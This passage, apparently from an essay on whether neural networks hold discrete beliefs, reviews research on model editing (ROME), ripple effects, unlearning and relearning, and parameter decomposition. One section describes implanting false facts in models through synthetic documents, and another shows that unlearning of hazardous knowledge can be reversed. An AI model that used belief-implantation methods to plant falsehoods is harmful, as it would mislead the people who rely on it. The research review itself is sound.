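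Replay requires extra training and old examples, or good imitations of them, and someone has to choose which examples to use. Zhang and colleagues tried a version that penalises a model for changing its answers to 100 selected questions. In the 9-billion-parameter model, questions about popular facts reduced the average flip rate from 79.8% to 68.0%, while randomly chosen questions reduced it only to 74.7%. In one test with the largest model, random questions raised the flip rate from 9% to 35%.

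*Weight protection* does not need old examples during the new training. The standard method, elastic weight consolidation, estimates how much each weight matters to what the network already does. It then adds a penalty to the loss:

L = L_A + (λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

where θᵢ* is the old value of weight i, Fᵢ is its estimated importance, and λ sets how strong the protection is. The cost is that the network may learn the new fact less well, especially if nearly every weight matters to something.

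Protecting weights one by one can also miss a harmless way to learn. In the memory that stores only France, Japan's cue is (1, 0), so only the first column of weights affects Japan's answer, and the penalty gives no reason to change the second. But any change to the first column alters France's answer by as much as Japan's, so learning Tokyo by changing that column alone disrupts the memory's recall of Paris. The harmless solution changes both columns so that their effects on France cancel.

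*Low-rank* updates restrict how the weights can change. The usual method, LoRA, freezes a weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, so that the layer uses W + BA. For a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix and a rank of 8, LoRA trains 16,000 numbers instead of a million. Biderman and colleagues found in 2024 that a model trained with LoRA forgets less than one whose weights are all trained, but also learns less.

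A low-rank update BA can still alter every entry of W. The step that made the memory confuse Paris with Tokyo had rank 1. Zhang and colleagues used LoRA throughout and still saw widespread damage. O'Neill and colleagues tried to prevent interference by making successive low-rank updates more orthogonal to one another. This reduced the measured overlap by more than half, but accuracy on the harder questions about earlier facts was 46.7% with this method and 44.4% without it. The overlap had been tiny to begin with. Overlap between a new update and the cues for old facts may matter more, and this method did not directly control it.

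### Whether rehearsal counts against separate beliefs

The example with capitals shows that a network may need to rehearse old facts when it learns a new one because of its learning rule, not because it cannot hold beliefs separately. If we start again from the memory that stores only France and add [[−0.5, 0.5], [2.5, −2.5]] instead of the table that ordinary training would add, we get [[1, 2], [3, −2]], which gives both capitals correctly without rehearsal. Ordinary training pairs the error with Japan's whole cue, (1, 0). The better rule pairs it with (1, −1), the direction of the part of Japan's cue that does not overlap with France's.

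Kortge (1990), in *Episodic Memory in Connectionist Networks*, proposed a rule for multilayer networks that works on a similar principle. After an error, the rule mainly changes weights from the parts of the input that are new to the network. Kortge trained networks to reproduce 15 patterns one at a time. They forgot much less with his rule than with standard training, even when all the patterns were variations on one original, but they learned each pattern more slowly. Because the networks' task was to reproduce their input, the output error showed which parts were new. The rule relied on this simple signal, which language models lack.

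Recent experiments also suggest that ordinary training often hides old facts without erasing them. O'Neill and colleagues examined cases where a model failed every question about a fact it had learned from repeated statements. In the median case, the fact's statement kept 69% of the increase in probability it had gained when the model learned it. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) describes models whose recall of old facts collapsed during training on new ones, recovered without the models seeing the old facts again, and then slowly declined. In a pretrained language model, removing a single direction from each weight update restored much of the lost recall. If one direction accounts for so much of the loss, training probably disrupted something that many facts share, such as how the model selects an answer, rather than overwriting the facts one by one.

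A defender of the original argument could reply that the learning rule is part of the system. Henry has no engineer to find a harmless change to his brain, so if human memory could learn only as McCloskey and Cohen's network did, people could not gain beliefs one at a time. This is a fair point, but people plainly can, so the network is a poor model of them. Rehearsal would not undermine their beliefs either. Some theories hold that the brain replays old memories while it stores new ones. If Henry's brain does this overnight, he still wakes up with one more belief than he had the day before.

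Zhang and colleagues found that rehearsing even five questions reduced the flips among facts the model did not rehearse. This makes rehearsal less troubling than if a network had to go over every old fact to keep it, which would mean rebuilding the whole store for each new belief. But most of the damage remained, and a network that learns facts together may still store them in a form that makes them hard to separate afterwards.

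## Editing or erasing one chosen fact

Using ordinary training to change one fact in a network can damage its knowledge of others, even when a harmless change to the weights exists. Some researchers have therefore tried to calculate the change that a single fact requires and make only that change. Others have tried to erase what a network knows about one subject without affecting the rest of its knowledge.

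When we judge their results, we have to separate the reasonable consequences of a change from damage to other facts. Someone who learns that the footballer Lionel Messi has joined Inter Miami should conclude that he now plays in the United States, but she shouldn't stop believing that he is Argentinian. Only the damage counts against functional distinctness, as with Henry's beliefs about the phone.

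### Rank-one editing

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced rank-one model editing, or ROME. ROME treats W, the second matrix of one feed-forward block, as a linear associative memory. The cue is the list of activations in the block's hidden units at a given token, and the answer is the list of numbers the block adds at that token. Suppose we want a model to place Seattle's Space Needle in Paris.

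Meng and colleagues first compute the cue, k*. They run the model on the name "Space Needle" after each of 50 short random texts, then average the hidden units' activations at the name's last token, because these depend partly on what comes before the name.

The next step is to find the new answer, v*. Nobody knows in advance which list of numbers would make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, so ROME searches for one. Keeping the weights fixed, it replaces the block's output at the last token of the name with a trial list, then adjusts the list until the model completes "The Space Needle is located in the city of" with "Paris". The search also penalises changes to what the model predicts after "Space Needle is a", so that the model still treats the Space Needle as the same kind of thing.

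Finally, we change W so that k* produces v*. Many changes would do this, and ROME picks the one that disturbs the answers to other cues least:

W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v* − Wk*) / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

The numerator of Λ is the difference between the new answer and the current one. C is the uncentered covariance of the cues, computed by summing kkᵀ over a large sample. Meng and colleagues collected this sample by running the model on Wikipedia text. Multiplying by C⁻¹ reduces the change along directions that other cues use heavily. The change is a single table (the outer product of two vectors), so it has rank one.

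### A two-dimensional example

The memory [[1, 2], [3, −2]] maps France (1, 1) to Paris (3, 1) and Japan (1, 0) to Tokyo (1, 3). It also maps (0, 1) to (2, −2), which we can call Peru and Lima. To change Japan's capital to Kyoto (2, 4), we have to add (1, 1) to the memory's output for Japan.

Adding up kkᵀ for the three cues gives C = [[2, 1], [1, 2]]. Its inverse is [[2/3, −1/3], [−1/3, 2/3]], so C⁻¹k* is (2/3, −1/3) and k*ᵀC⁻¹k* is 2/3. Λ is therefore (1.5, 1.5), and the table to add is [[1, −0.5], [1, −0.5]]. The edited memory, [[2, 1.5], [4, −2.5]], returns exactly (2, 4) for Japan. It returns (3.5, 1.5) for France and (1.5, −2.5) for Peru, so every number in those two results is off by 0.5.

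Ordinary training would pair the change with Japan's own cue and add [[1, 0], [1, 0]]. This would leave Peru's answer unchanged but shift both numbers in France's answer by 1, for twice the total squared error of ROME's edit. If the network never used Peru's cue, C would be [[2, 1], [1, 1]], and ROME would add [[1, −1], [1, −1]], which leaves France's answer unchanged. How cleanly we can change one fact therefore depends on which other cues the network uses. The formula also protects common cues better than rare ones, because common cues contribute more to C.

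Anyone who knows which table ROME added can subtract it. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) explains how to identify the edited layer from the rank-one form of the change, even without a record of the edit. A fact inserted this way is easy to remove, but that does not show whether facts learned in training are equally easy to remove.

### How researchers score an edit

Researchers usually check whether the edited model gives the new answer, whether it still does so when they reword the question, and whether it leaves other subjects alone. Meng and colleagues built a set of 21,919 false statements for this purpose. They counted an edit as successful if the model now gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one. For other subjects that shared the old answer, the old one had to stay ahead. On GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, they got these results:

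| Method | New answer ahead | Ahead when reworded | Old answer ahead for other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22% | 25% | 78% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100% | 88% | 40% |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 99% | 49% | 70% |
| ROME | 100% | 96% | 75% |

By these measures, ROME changed what the model had learned about one subject with little effect on others. After Meng and colleagues changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, the model generated text crediting him with the first vaccine. Its text about the physicist Robert Millikan wrongly called him an astronomer both before and after the edit.

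However, the edits work in only one direction. Meng and colleagues found that a model stores "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" separately from "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", so changing both takes two edits. A person who changed her mind about one of these sentences would normally change it about the other. ROME therefore seems to change only what the model recalls when it reads a particular name, which is narrower than a belief.

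### Ripple effects

A *ripple effect* is a change in other facts caused by changing one fact in a model. Roi Cohen and colleagues introduced the term in 2023, along with a test called RippleEdits, which checks whether a model's outputs reflect the consequences of an edit. For example, if an edit adds the fact that Jack Depp is Johnny Depp's son, the model should also output that he is Lily-Rose Depp's brother.

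Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, applied five editing methods to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, and measured how the edits spread to other facts. On average, 62.5% of the facts that should have changed did so correctly, but 64.7% of the facts that should have stayed the same went from right to wrong. For ROME, the figures were 60.5% and 65.9%.

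The damage is surprising because ROME had seemed to do little harm to the same model in 2022, when the model's score on facts about other subjects fell only from 83% to 79%. Huang and colleagues instead asked about facts close to the edited one, including facts about the same subject.

ROME's design puts other facts about the edited subject at risk. In "Messi plays for" and "Messi was born in", the model computes the same cue at "Messi", because later words don't affect the computation there. The new answer v* therefore replaces everything that the block supplies about Messi, and only the penalty for changing the model's predictions after "Messi is a" protects the other facts. Editing this block thus replaces something closer to a bundle of information about Messi than to a single fact. That doesn't show that the whole model stores these facts inseparably, since a better choice of v* might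 preserve the others.

Better methods can reduce the damage while spreading more of the right consequences. Of the five, the one that spread the right consequences most often (68.2% of the time) also did the least damage, affecting 54.5% of nearby facts. A new method by Huang and colleagues plans the answers for related facts together and improved both kinds of score by at least 7%. Still, damage to more than half of the nearby facts is strong evidence that existing methods can't change one belief without damaging others.

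### Predicting which facts an edit will disturb

In a linear associative memory, crosstalk depends on how much the cues overlap. In *CLARE-ty Amid Chaos*, Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026) tested whether something similar holds for edits to language models. Before any edit, they compared the model's activations for each pair of facts, taken from a single middle layer at the last token of each fact's subject. They then edited one fact and measured how much the model's output for the other shifted.

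Baser and colleagues used five editing methods on three models, with 1,000 pairs of facts for each model. The rank correlation between pattern similarity and shift size ranged from 0.70 to 0.92. An older measure, which compares the two facts' gradients, gave correlations of only 0.31 to 0.69. However, they chose the pairs to cover a wide range of shifts, which probably makes the correlations higher than they would be for random pairs. A shift in the output also does not necessarily change the answer, and it may be a proper consequence of the edit.

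In another example from the paper, editing a political fact changes the model's answer about music. No rational believer would make that change, so it counts as damage. But if we can predict which facts an edit will disturb, we can add them to the facts the edit must preserve.

### Erasing a subject

*Unlearning* is the deliberate removal of knowledge from a trained model. Engineers usually use it to remove a whole subject, such as knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon. A common method trains the model to do worse on the chosen material while keeping its performance on other material.

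Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *RippleBench*, measured how far the losses spread. They started from 584 topics in a test of hazardous biology and found Wikipedia articles at increasing distances in meaning from each one. A language model then wrote 352,961 multiple-choice questions about the articles. For each distance x, the ripple effect is

R(x) = the average of A(c) − A′(c) over all topics c at distance x

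where A(c) is the model's accuracy on topic c before unlearning and A′(c) its accuracy afterwards.

Rinberg and colleagues tested eight unlearning methods on Llama3-8B-Instruct. With all eight, accuracy fell most near the erased topics and less on more distant ones. With ELM, accuracy recovered smoothly as the topics became less related. With TAR and GradDiff, it dropped steeply and stayed low even for distant topics. Since all eight methods started from the same model, the way that model stored its knowledge cannot explain these differences. When Rinberg and colleagues repeated the test on three other models, the accuracy curves were nearly identical. The amount of damage therefore seems to depend mainly on the method.

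The curves do not distinguish damage from reasonable consequences, because two topics can be close in meaning without either depending on the other. Some of the distances are also odd. The article nearest to Agent Orange, a herbicide used in the Vietnam War, was about a music album of the same name.

Performance fell much more on the original test questions than on new questions about the same topics. Rinberg and colleagues think the methods may suppress particular wordings and leave the underlying knowledge largely in place. The new questions may also differ from the original ones in other ways, such as difficulty, so a stronger test would try to recover the erased knowledge.

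### Whether erased facts return

Retraining a model on the material it has supposedly erased is a poor test of whether the material is gone, because the model may learn it again. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, avoided this problem. They erased a set of facts that don't help predict one another, such as the years of various historical events. They then retrained the model on 628 of these facts and tested it on the other 157.

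On the 157 questions, the retrained model regained at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model reached after the same retraining. This held for every unlearning method tested, as long as the facts came from the model's original training and the unlearning had done little harm elsewhere. If unlearning had removed the facts, the retrained model could only have guessed the answers. Since the questions were multiple-choice, guessing accounts for part of the score, but not most of it. Facts that the model had learned in a later round of training were harder to recover.

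Deeb and Roger also define what real removal would require. If a method truly erased the fact that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948, for example, the resulting weights would contain no evidence of whether the model had originally learned 1948 or 1949. None of the methods they tested came close to this for facts the model learned in its original training.

Doshi and Stickland (2024) found in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* that training on unrelated data restored almost all of the performance a model had lost through unlearning. Simple rewording, or showing the model five examples first, could raise accuracy on the supposedly erased material more than tenfold. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) still describes current techniques as fragile.

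These failures do not show that the facts are inseparable. Retraining on some facts brought back others that were independent of them, so unlearning had probably disrupted something they all relied on, as much ordinary forgetting does. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum would describe this as losing access to beliefs that are still stored. A dispositionalist might conclude that the model had at least partly stopped believing the facts, because it no longer answered questions about them. On either view, nobody had removed just one stored fact and observed the effect on the others.

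### Many changes in a row

Small disturbances can add up. In the example with capitals, changing Japan's answer moved France's from (3, 1) to (3.5, 1.5). If we use ROME again to restore France's answer, Japan's new answer shifts from (2, 4) to (1.75, 3.75), and Peru's moves further from Lima, to (1.25, −2.75).

Calculating all the changes together can avoid part of this problem. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, edited 500 facts in one batch, in models that generate text by filling in blanks. Between 82% and 95% of the edits produced the new answer, depending on the model and settings. But people acquire beliefs over time and can't wait to store them all in one batch.

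Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, examined sequences of 6 to 100 erasure requests. In some runs, the model's accuracy collapsed on both the erased material and the material it was supposed to keep, but brief retraining restored both. In others, the collapse was permanent. In one case, a model seemed to permanently lose the chosen material and nothing else. The main test retrained the models on the erased material, so it cannot fully distinguish recovering knowledge from learning it again. It does show that repeated requests can do broad damage, some of which hides knowledge without destroying it.

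### How deeply models believe implanted facts

An edited model may repeat a new fact without believing it. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, therefore measured three things:

- Generality: does the model use the fact in tasks that depend on it only indirectly?
- Robustness: does it stand by the fact when someone argues against it or asks it to look for errors?
- Internal representation: do its activation patterns for the fact resemble those for things it already took to be true?

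They implanted 24 false facts, usually one at a time, in a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. The facts ranged from plausible political news to the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. They compared three methods. The simplest was a persuasive prompt that presented the fact as true. AlphaEdit, a successor to ROME, restricts weight changes to directions that leave the responses to a sample of other cues unchanged. *Synthetic document finetuning* trained the model on 40,000 invented articles, textbook passages and similar texts that took the fact for granted, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

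AlphaEdit did poorly on generality and robustness. It often implanted one aspect of a fact without the others. With a persuasive prompt, the model used the facts in related tasks but often gave them up when challenged. Training on documents usually did well on both. A model trained to believe that cakes bake at 450°F, not 350°F, used the higher temperature when writing software for an oven and took it into account when estimating a bakery's maintenance costs. The comparison is somewhat unfair to AlphaEdit because it is designed for short associations, and Slocum and colleagues had to break each detailed story into single sentences for it.

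Even training on documents did not implant absurd facts deeply. The model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Like Ellen with her Spanish nouns, the model had only some of the dispositions that go with the belief.

For a stricter test of internal representation, Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller model and added 20 facts the model had already learned to the test set. They trained a simple classifier on the activations for 59 of these facts to tell true from false, then tested it on the remaining one. The classifier detected most of the implanted falsehoods, but it missed all of the invented events dated after the model's training data ended and three of the five dated shortly before.

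The model might also only be pretending to believe the fact. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) warns against assuming that a model believes what such training teaches it. To test this, Slocum and colleagues told a model without the training to pretend that a fact was true. It did well on direct questions but poorly when they also told it to scrutinise its reasoning. Models trained on documents held up much better, so they were probably not just pretending.

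Implanting a fact doesn't require a large change to the weights. Rank-one updates also worked, though they needed ten passes through the documents instead of one. Most facts took between 1 and 5 million tokens of text to implant. This is very different from telling Henry where his keys are, and the training adds a whole story with supporting details rather than a single belief.

### What an implanted fact does to other beliefs

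A forum post, *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?*, looked for both kinds of spread in two smaller Llama models. It used a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations and scores each statement from 0 (false) to 1 (true). In the 8-billion-parameter model, training on false baking instructions raised the target statement's score from 0.09 to 0.47, but the average score of 20 related statements barely changed. In the 3-billion-parameter model, the average for related statements rose by 0.27. Some of these statements were only loosely connected to the implanted fact. For example, the post treated schools updating their science curricula as a consequence of discovering a dwarf planet, but a rational person who came to believe in the discovery might hardly change her mind about the curricula.

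Unrelated beliefs also changed. In the larger model, the average score for simple truths, such as that the Great Wall is in China, fell from 0.90 to between 0.70 and 0.83, depending on the implanted fact. Simple falsehoods stayed below 0.05, so the model could still tell truths from falsehoods. The post attributes the decline to the false content, but training on mathematics problems also lowered the score for truths, to 0.80, so some of the decline may come from training on any unusual material.

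Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, found similar damage with a different test. Models trained on documents about one false fact became worse at telling real people, places and things from invented ones, although their scores on three standard ability tests barely changed. Much of this damage seems avoidable. Sutradhar and Roger trained another model on documents about many false facts, with a label before each document stating its false fact. This model kept most of its ability to tell real from invented, and it often acted on new facts given in the label.

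A model can also bring up an implanted fact where it is irrelevant. Slocum and colleagues trained a model to believe that Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, had done very well in trials. The model then mentioned the drug when asked about careers in healthcare policy. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) found that such training biases a model's activations towards the implanted fact, and that mixing unrelated text into the training data reduces the bias. A person who kept mentioning Relyvrio would seem preoccupied with it, but we wouldn't conclude that she had lost any of her other beliefs.

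## Searching trained weights for separable parts

Ramsey and colleagues conceded that a hidden code in the weights would seriously undermine their argument. Successful edits do not show that a network has such a code, because editing adds new structures. To look for one, researchers have to work out what parts the weights of an ordinary trained network already have.

### Looking for facts in neurons and layers

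Some researchers looked for each fact in a few hidden units. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) describes how Dai and colleagues checked their "knowledge neurons" by turning the units' activations up or down to see whether the model expressed the fact more or less strongly.

Meng and colleagues used a method called *causal tracing* to look for facts in a model's layers. Given "The Space Needle is in the city of", a model assigns "Seattle" a probability of 92%. Adding random noise to the numbers that represent "The Space Needle" reduces this to 0.1%. The experimenter then runs the model again with the noise, but copies in the original activations at one token and a few neighbouring layers. If the probability of "Seattle" recovers, the copied activations carried information about where the Space Needle is.

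If causal tracing showed where a model stores a fact, we would expect edits to work best there. Hase and colleagues tested this on 652 facts in GPT-J. At the layer that ROME normally edits, facts with stronger tracing results were slightly harder to change (correlation −0.13), and at most other layers there was almost no relationship. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in how well edits worked. Adding each fact's tracing result raised this only to 94.8%. Tracing was hardly more useful for choosing where to erase a fact.

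One reason may be that causal tracing measures activations. It shows where information passes while the model recalls a fact, which need not be where the weights store it. Hase and colleagues also suggest that an edit in one layer can override information from other layers, so a successful edit does not show where the fact is stored either. In *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, Christensen and Smith (2025) switched off the whole feed-forward block in GPT-2 small that was best for editing a fact, and the model still recalled the fact. They conclude that the fact was not stored in that block, but a fact stored in several layers would also survive the loss of one.

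### Dividing the weights into rank-one parts

*Parameter decomposition* does not assume that facts or mechanisms line up with neurons or layers. It began with *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), which treats a mechanism as a direction in the space of all a network's weights. The most developed version is in Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. They write each weight matrix as a sum:

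W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + … + Δ

Each term is a rank-one table, like those in a linear associative memory. It responds to activations along the direction v and writes its output along the direction u. Δ is whatever the other parts leave over. Since one can divide a matrix in endless ways, Bushnaq and colleagues train the parts to meet four conditions:

- The parts add up to the original weights.
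- The network needs as few of them as possible on any one input.
- The parts it needs produce the right output whichever of the other parts are present.
- Each part is as simple as possible. Besides having rank one, it should matter on few inputs, so that unrelated mechanisms do not end up in the same part.

Requiring each input to use few parts can help us choose between divisions, as the example with capitals shows. The matrix [[2, 1], [2, −1]] is the sum of the tables for France and Japan, but also of the tables for Peru and Egypt. Suppose the network only ever sends the cues for France and Japan. Each cue then needs one part if we divide the matrix into the tables for those two countries, but both parts if we divide it into the tables for Peru and Egypt. The inputs can therefore give us a reason to prefer one division even when the weights alone do not.

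To enforce the condition about the other parts, Bushnaq and colleagues train a second network to estimate each part's importance, g, at each token, from 0 to 1. They then multiply the part by

m = g + (1 − g)r

where r can be any number from 0 to 1. A part with an importance of 1 always stays at full strength, while a part with an importance of 0 can take any strength. During training, they choose some values of r at random and use an optimiser to find others that do as much damage to the output as possible.

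Without this condition, it would be easy to find a discrete code where there is none. One could invent a part for every training sentence that reproduces the network's output for that sentence, and switch on only that part when the sentence appears. The result would be a lookup table unrelated to how the network works. The condition rules this out because the invented parts would interfere with each other whenever more than one was on. It also comes close to a test of functional distinctness, since one must be able to remove the parts not needed for an input without changing the output.

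### Ten thousand parts in a small language model

Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They divided its 24 weight matrices into 38,912 parts, of which the model used about 10,000. On average, 205 parts mattered at each token. They did not decompose the embedding table, which contains more than half of the model's parameters.

With all the parts present, the model predicted text almost as well as before. With only the parts that mattered at each token, it did about as well as the original model had 8–12% of the way through training. The decomposition also only partly met the condition about removal. When an optimiser searched for a harmful combination of unneeded parts to weaken or remove, the output changed moderately after 20 steps and was completely different after 320. Bushnaq and colleagues think perfect robustness shouldn't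 be required, because an optimiser can add up many tiny disturbances that would normally cancel out. But they expect that a better decomposition could be much more robust than theirs.

Bushnaq and colleagues compared their parts with *transcoders*, which replace a feed-forward block with a wider layer in which few units are active at once. With the same number of active elements, their parts preserved the model's predictions better, but this advantage disappeared when they trained both methods for the same goal. The methods differed more clearly in how many elements they found. Larger transcoders found more features, partly by splitting broad features into narrower ones. When the researchers allowed eight times as many parts, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, counted slightly differently from the figure above. The number of parts therefore seems to depend more on the network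 than on the researchers' settings.

A part found in a single decomposition run may not be a real unit of the network. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, 2026) compares two decompositions of this model that started from different random numbers. The directions of their best-matching parts had an average cosine similarity of about 0.5, where 1 means identical. Some of this disagreement is harmless, because there is more than one way to divide a mechanism that needs several rank-one parts.

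### A pronoun and an emoticon

After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 59%. Bushnaq and colleagues found 150 parts that mattered for this prediction. Two routes through the network contributed most. One carries the information that the subject is female, using attention in the last layer to move it from "princess" to "lost". When they removed a single part near the end of this route, the model's top prediction became "his". The other route responds to the verb and makes a pronoun more likely.

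Without the requirement that the other parts be removable in any combination, the circuit could be reduced to six parts, which alone gave "her" a probability of 90%. But when an optimiser chose harmful strengths for the other parts, the probability fell below 0.05%, compared with 44% for the circuit of 150 parts. Six parts are enough to produce the word, but many others help keep the full model from predicting something else.

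For "The prince lost", 95 of the same 150 parts mattered at the same positions, but the parts that carry the information that the subject is female did not matter. We can therefore establish that a mechanism contributed to one prediction and not to another, even though all the weights were present both times. Ramsey and colleagues thought it made no sense to ask this kind of question about Network A, although they were asking about representations of propositions.

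Bushnaq and colleagues also found six parts in the third layer that respond to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)", but not to the same character elsewhere. They edited the output direction of one part by hand so that it strongly favoured the letter "o", and the model began to complete emoticons as surprised faces.

The edit had side effects on other text. For comparison, Bushnaq and colleagues trained low-rank updates to produce the same change. An update trained on 10 examples disturbed the text near emoticons less than the hand edit did, but disturbed text in general more. An update trained on 947 examples disturbed both less than the hand edit did. The researchers also say they picked a favourable case, in which the model had a few parts devoted to the task. So the edit shows that some parts have a predictable use, but not that changing one has no other effects.

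### Parts for single facts

Most of the parts described by Bushnaq and colleagues help with grammar or punctuation. Some respond to "is" after "it" or "there", for example, and others to a bracket that still needs closing. One part on the route from "princess" responds to women's names, other words about women and some scientific text, so it is not a record of a fact about princesses. None of the parts they describe is dedicated to a single fact. However, they examined only a few of the model's behaviours, and they left out the embedding table, which may hold much of a small model's knowledge.

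Christensen and Smith looked directly for facts in the weights of GPT-2 small. They used an earlier version of the method to decompose the model on just two sentences, "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of basketball" and "Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf". In the first feed-forward block, they found two parts that were active only for Bryant's name and one that was active only for Woods's. Suppressing the parts for one athlete made the model much less likely to name his sport, but largely didn't affect its recall of the other athlete's sport or 100 other facts. The model still answered "Tiger Woods" when asked for the most famous athlete in golf.

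The removed parts may do more than store one fact. A part that responds to "Woods" after "Tiger" might help the model recognise the man, so removing it might also weaken the model's recall of his nationality or career. Christensen and Smith do not report results for other facts about Woods. When the model has only two sentences to tell apart, any part that distinguishes the two men can look like a record of their sports.

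Vigouroux and Sharkey reduced this risk by training on ordinary text alongside the sentences of interest. They studied how a 12-layer model completes two common lines of Python, "import numpy as np" and "import pandas as pd". Some parts mattered only for "np", some only for "pd", and some for both. Removing the parts specific to each completion erased the two completions and barely changed the model's behaviour on other text. They then swapped the output directions of two pairs of parts, and the model completed "numpy" with "pd" and "pandas" with "np". The decomposition had not been trained to allow such swaps, so this is good evidence that the parts do what they seem to do.

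Even here, the number of parts depends on how much text the decomposition covers. Vigouroux and Sharkey targeted just two lines of code in the smaller model that Bushnaq and colleagues had decomposed, and those lines needed 77 parts. When the decomposition covered all kinds of text, the same lines needed 1,708. The targeted method can merge two parts if they are always active together on the chosen lines. A single part that seems to store a fact might therefore split into many once the decomposition covers everything else the network does.

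### Discrete mechanisms and discrete beliefs

A mechanism is discrete if one can remove or change it without disturbing the network's other behavior. A discrete belief must also have content that can be true or false, and the thinker must be able to use it for more than one purpose. A mechanism that detects open brackets has no such content, or at most has it briefly when it detects a particular bracket.

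The parts for "np" come closer to a standing belief, because one could describe them as storing the fact that programmers abbreviate "numpy" as "np". But someone who came to believe that the abbreviation was "pd" would also use "pd" later in her program and give it if asked. Vigouroux and Sharkey don't report testing whether the model does either after the swap, which hardly affected its predictions of "np" in unrelated contexts. They call these memorised sequences a relatively easy target and expect knowledge about the world to be harder to edit.

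Other parts serve several facts at once. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) describes a part of GPT-2 small that responds to NBC, ABC and Fox, and passes information to another part that is active in text about news generally. Removing the first part would probably affect what the model can do with all three names. This sharing need not support Ramsey and colleagues, because the facts about the capitals of France and Japan shared every weight, and one could still remove either. Each fact might be a different combination of shared parts.

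Shared parts also don't show that facts are separable. Showing that would require finding a change to the weights that disrupts one combination and spares the rest. If a shared part applies a general rule about broadcasters, there may be no separate fact about NBC to remove, just as there may be no separate fact about dogs in Network A.

Finding the parts may not tell us which of Clouseau's two beliefs he used, either. Vigouroux and Sharkey built a toy network that learned to copy a number in two attention layers, either of which was enough. Their decomposition missed many of the parts involved because it selects the fewest parts that reproduce the output. This is Stich's objection to Clark's test in another form. Measuring how strongly each part responds to an input, whether or not the output depends on it, might show that both layers were active, but only if the decomposition had identified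 the parts in both.

### Parts that do not act independently

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) calls this family of methods linear because the parts add up to the weights. The parts' effects on the output need not add up. Suppose one part adds 3 to the total that reaches a hidden unit, a second part subtracts 2, and the unit turns negative totals into zero. The unit's activation is 1 with both parts present, 3 with only the first, and 0 with only the second. The first part therefore raises the activation by 1 when the second is present and by 3 when it is absent.

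One might object that a sum of weights is then the wrong place to look for mechanisms. The training addresses part of this objection, because it runs the whole network, including its nonlinear functions, while varying the parts that an input does not need. But it does not limit how the needed parts interact. The circuit for "her" shows roughly how strongly each part influenced others on that sentence, which is not enough to calculate the model's output. Bushnaq and colleagues have some early evidence that the interactions are simpler than they could have been. They also acknowledge that one has to assume networks like this have underlying mechanisms at all.

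The objection is less serious for beliefs than it sounds, because folk psychology treats beliefs as discrete even though the effects of a belief also depend on what else a person believes.

### Larger models

Cao and colleagues tried the method of Bushnaq and colleagues on one weight matrix in each of two larger models, with about 2 and 8 billion parameters. They showed a language model four texts on which one part was active and a fifth on which a different part was active, and asked it to pick the odd one out. It was right 20% and 22% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. With their own method, which ties each part to a feature in the network's activations, it was right 62% and 57% of the time. High scores on this test show that a part responds to similar texts, but Shi and colleagues caution that a network may not use a feature even if people can describe it well.

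Cao and colleagues therefore also removed parts to see what changed. In the 8-billion-parameter model, removing the parts most relevant to a chosen feature was 6.7 times as selective as removing the same number at random. Even so, the chosen feature changed only about 5% as much as the other features. They had left out the training that makes unneeded parts removable in any combination, because its effects on their results were mixed or harmful. Their parts are easier to interpret in large models, but they have not shown that the parts are functionally distinct.

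## Whether occurrent thoughts are discrete

An activation pattern is a definite state. When Network A processes a sentence, its hidden units take on four particular numbers. Even so, occurrent thoughts may not be discrete, because people can have more than one at once. Harry can notice that a colleague's tie is hideous while he follows what the colleague is telling him about the budget. If one pattern contains both thoughts, they are discrete only if each is a separable part of it. So the question of whether standing beliefs that share weights are discrete also arises for occurrent thoughts that share activations.

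A transformer has more room for separate thoughts than Network A. It computes a list of activations for every token at every layer, so a model with 50 layers computes 50,000 lists for a text of 1,000 tokens, and it can use earlier tokens when it processes later ones. Two thoughts might therefore be in different lists. But a single list also represents several things. In Beckmann's example, the list for "Jordan" comes to represent the name before it, the man and the sport he plays.

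### Three features in two dimensions

Researchers usually look for the separable parts of a pattern among a network's features. A layer with a thousand units has at most a thousand mutually orthogonal directions, but it can represent more than a thousand features if their directions overlap, which is called *feature superposition*.

Shi and colleagues use an example with three features in a layer of two units. Each feature's direction is an arrow of length 1 at 120 degrees to the other two, so the dot product of any two arrows is −0.5. The activation pattern is the sum of the arrows for the active features. To read a feature, we take the dot product of the pattern with that feature's arrow and replace negative results with zero.

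| Active features | Dot products with the three arrows | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| First only | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
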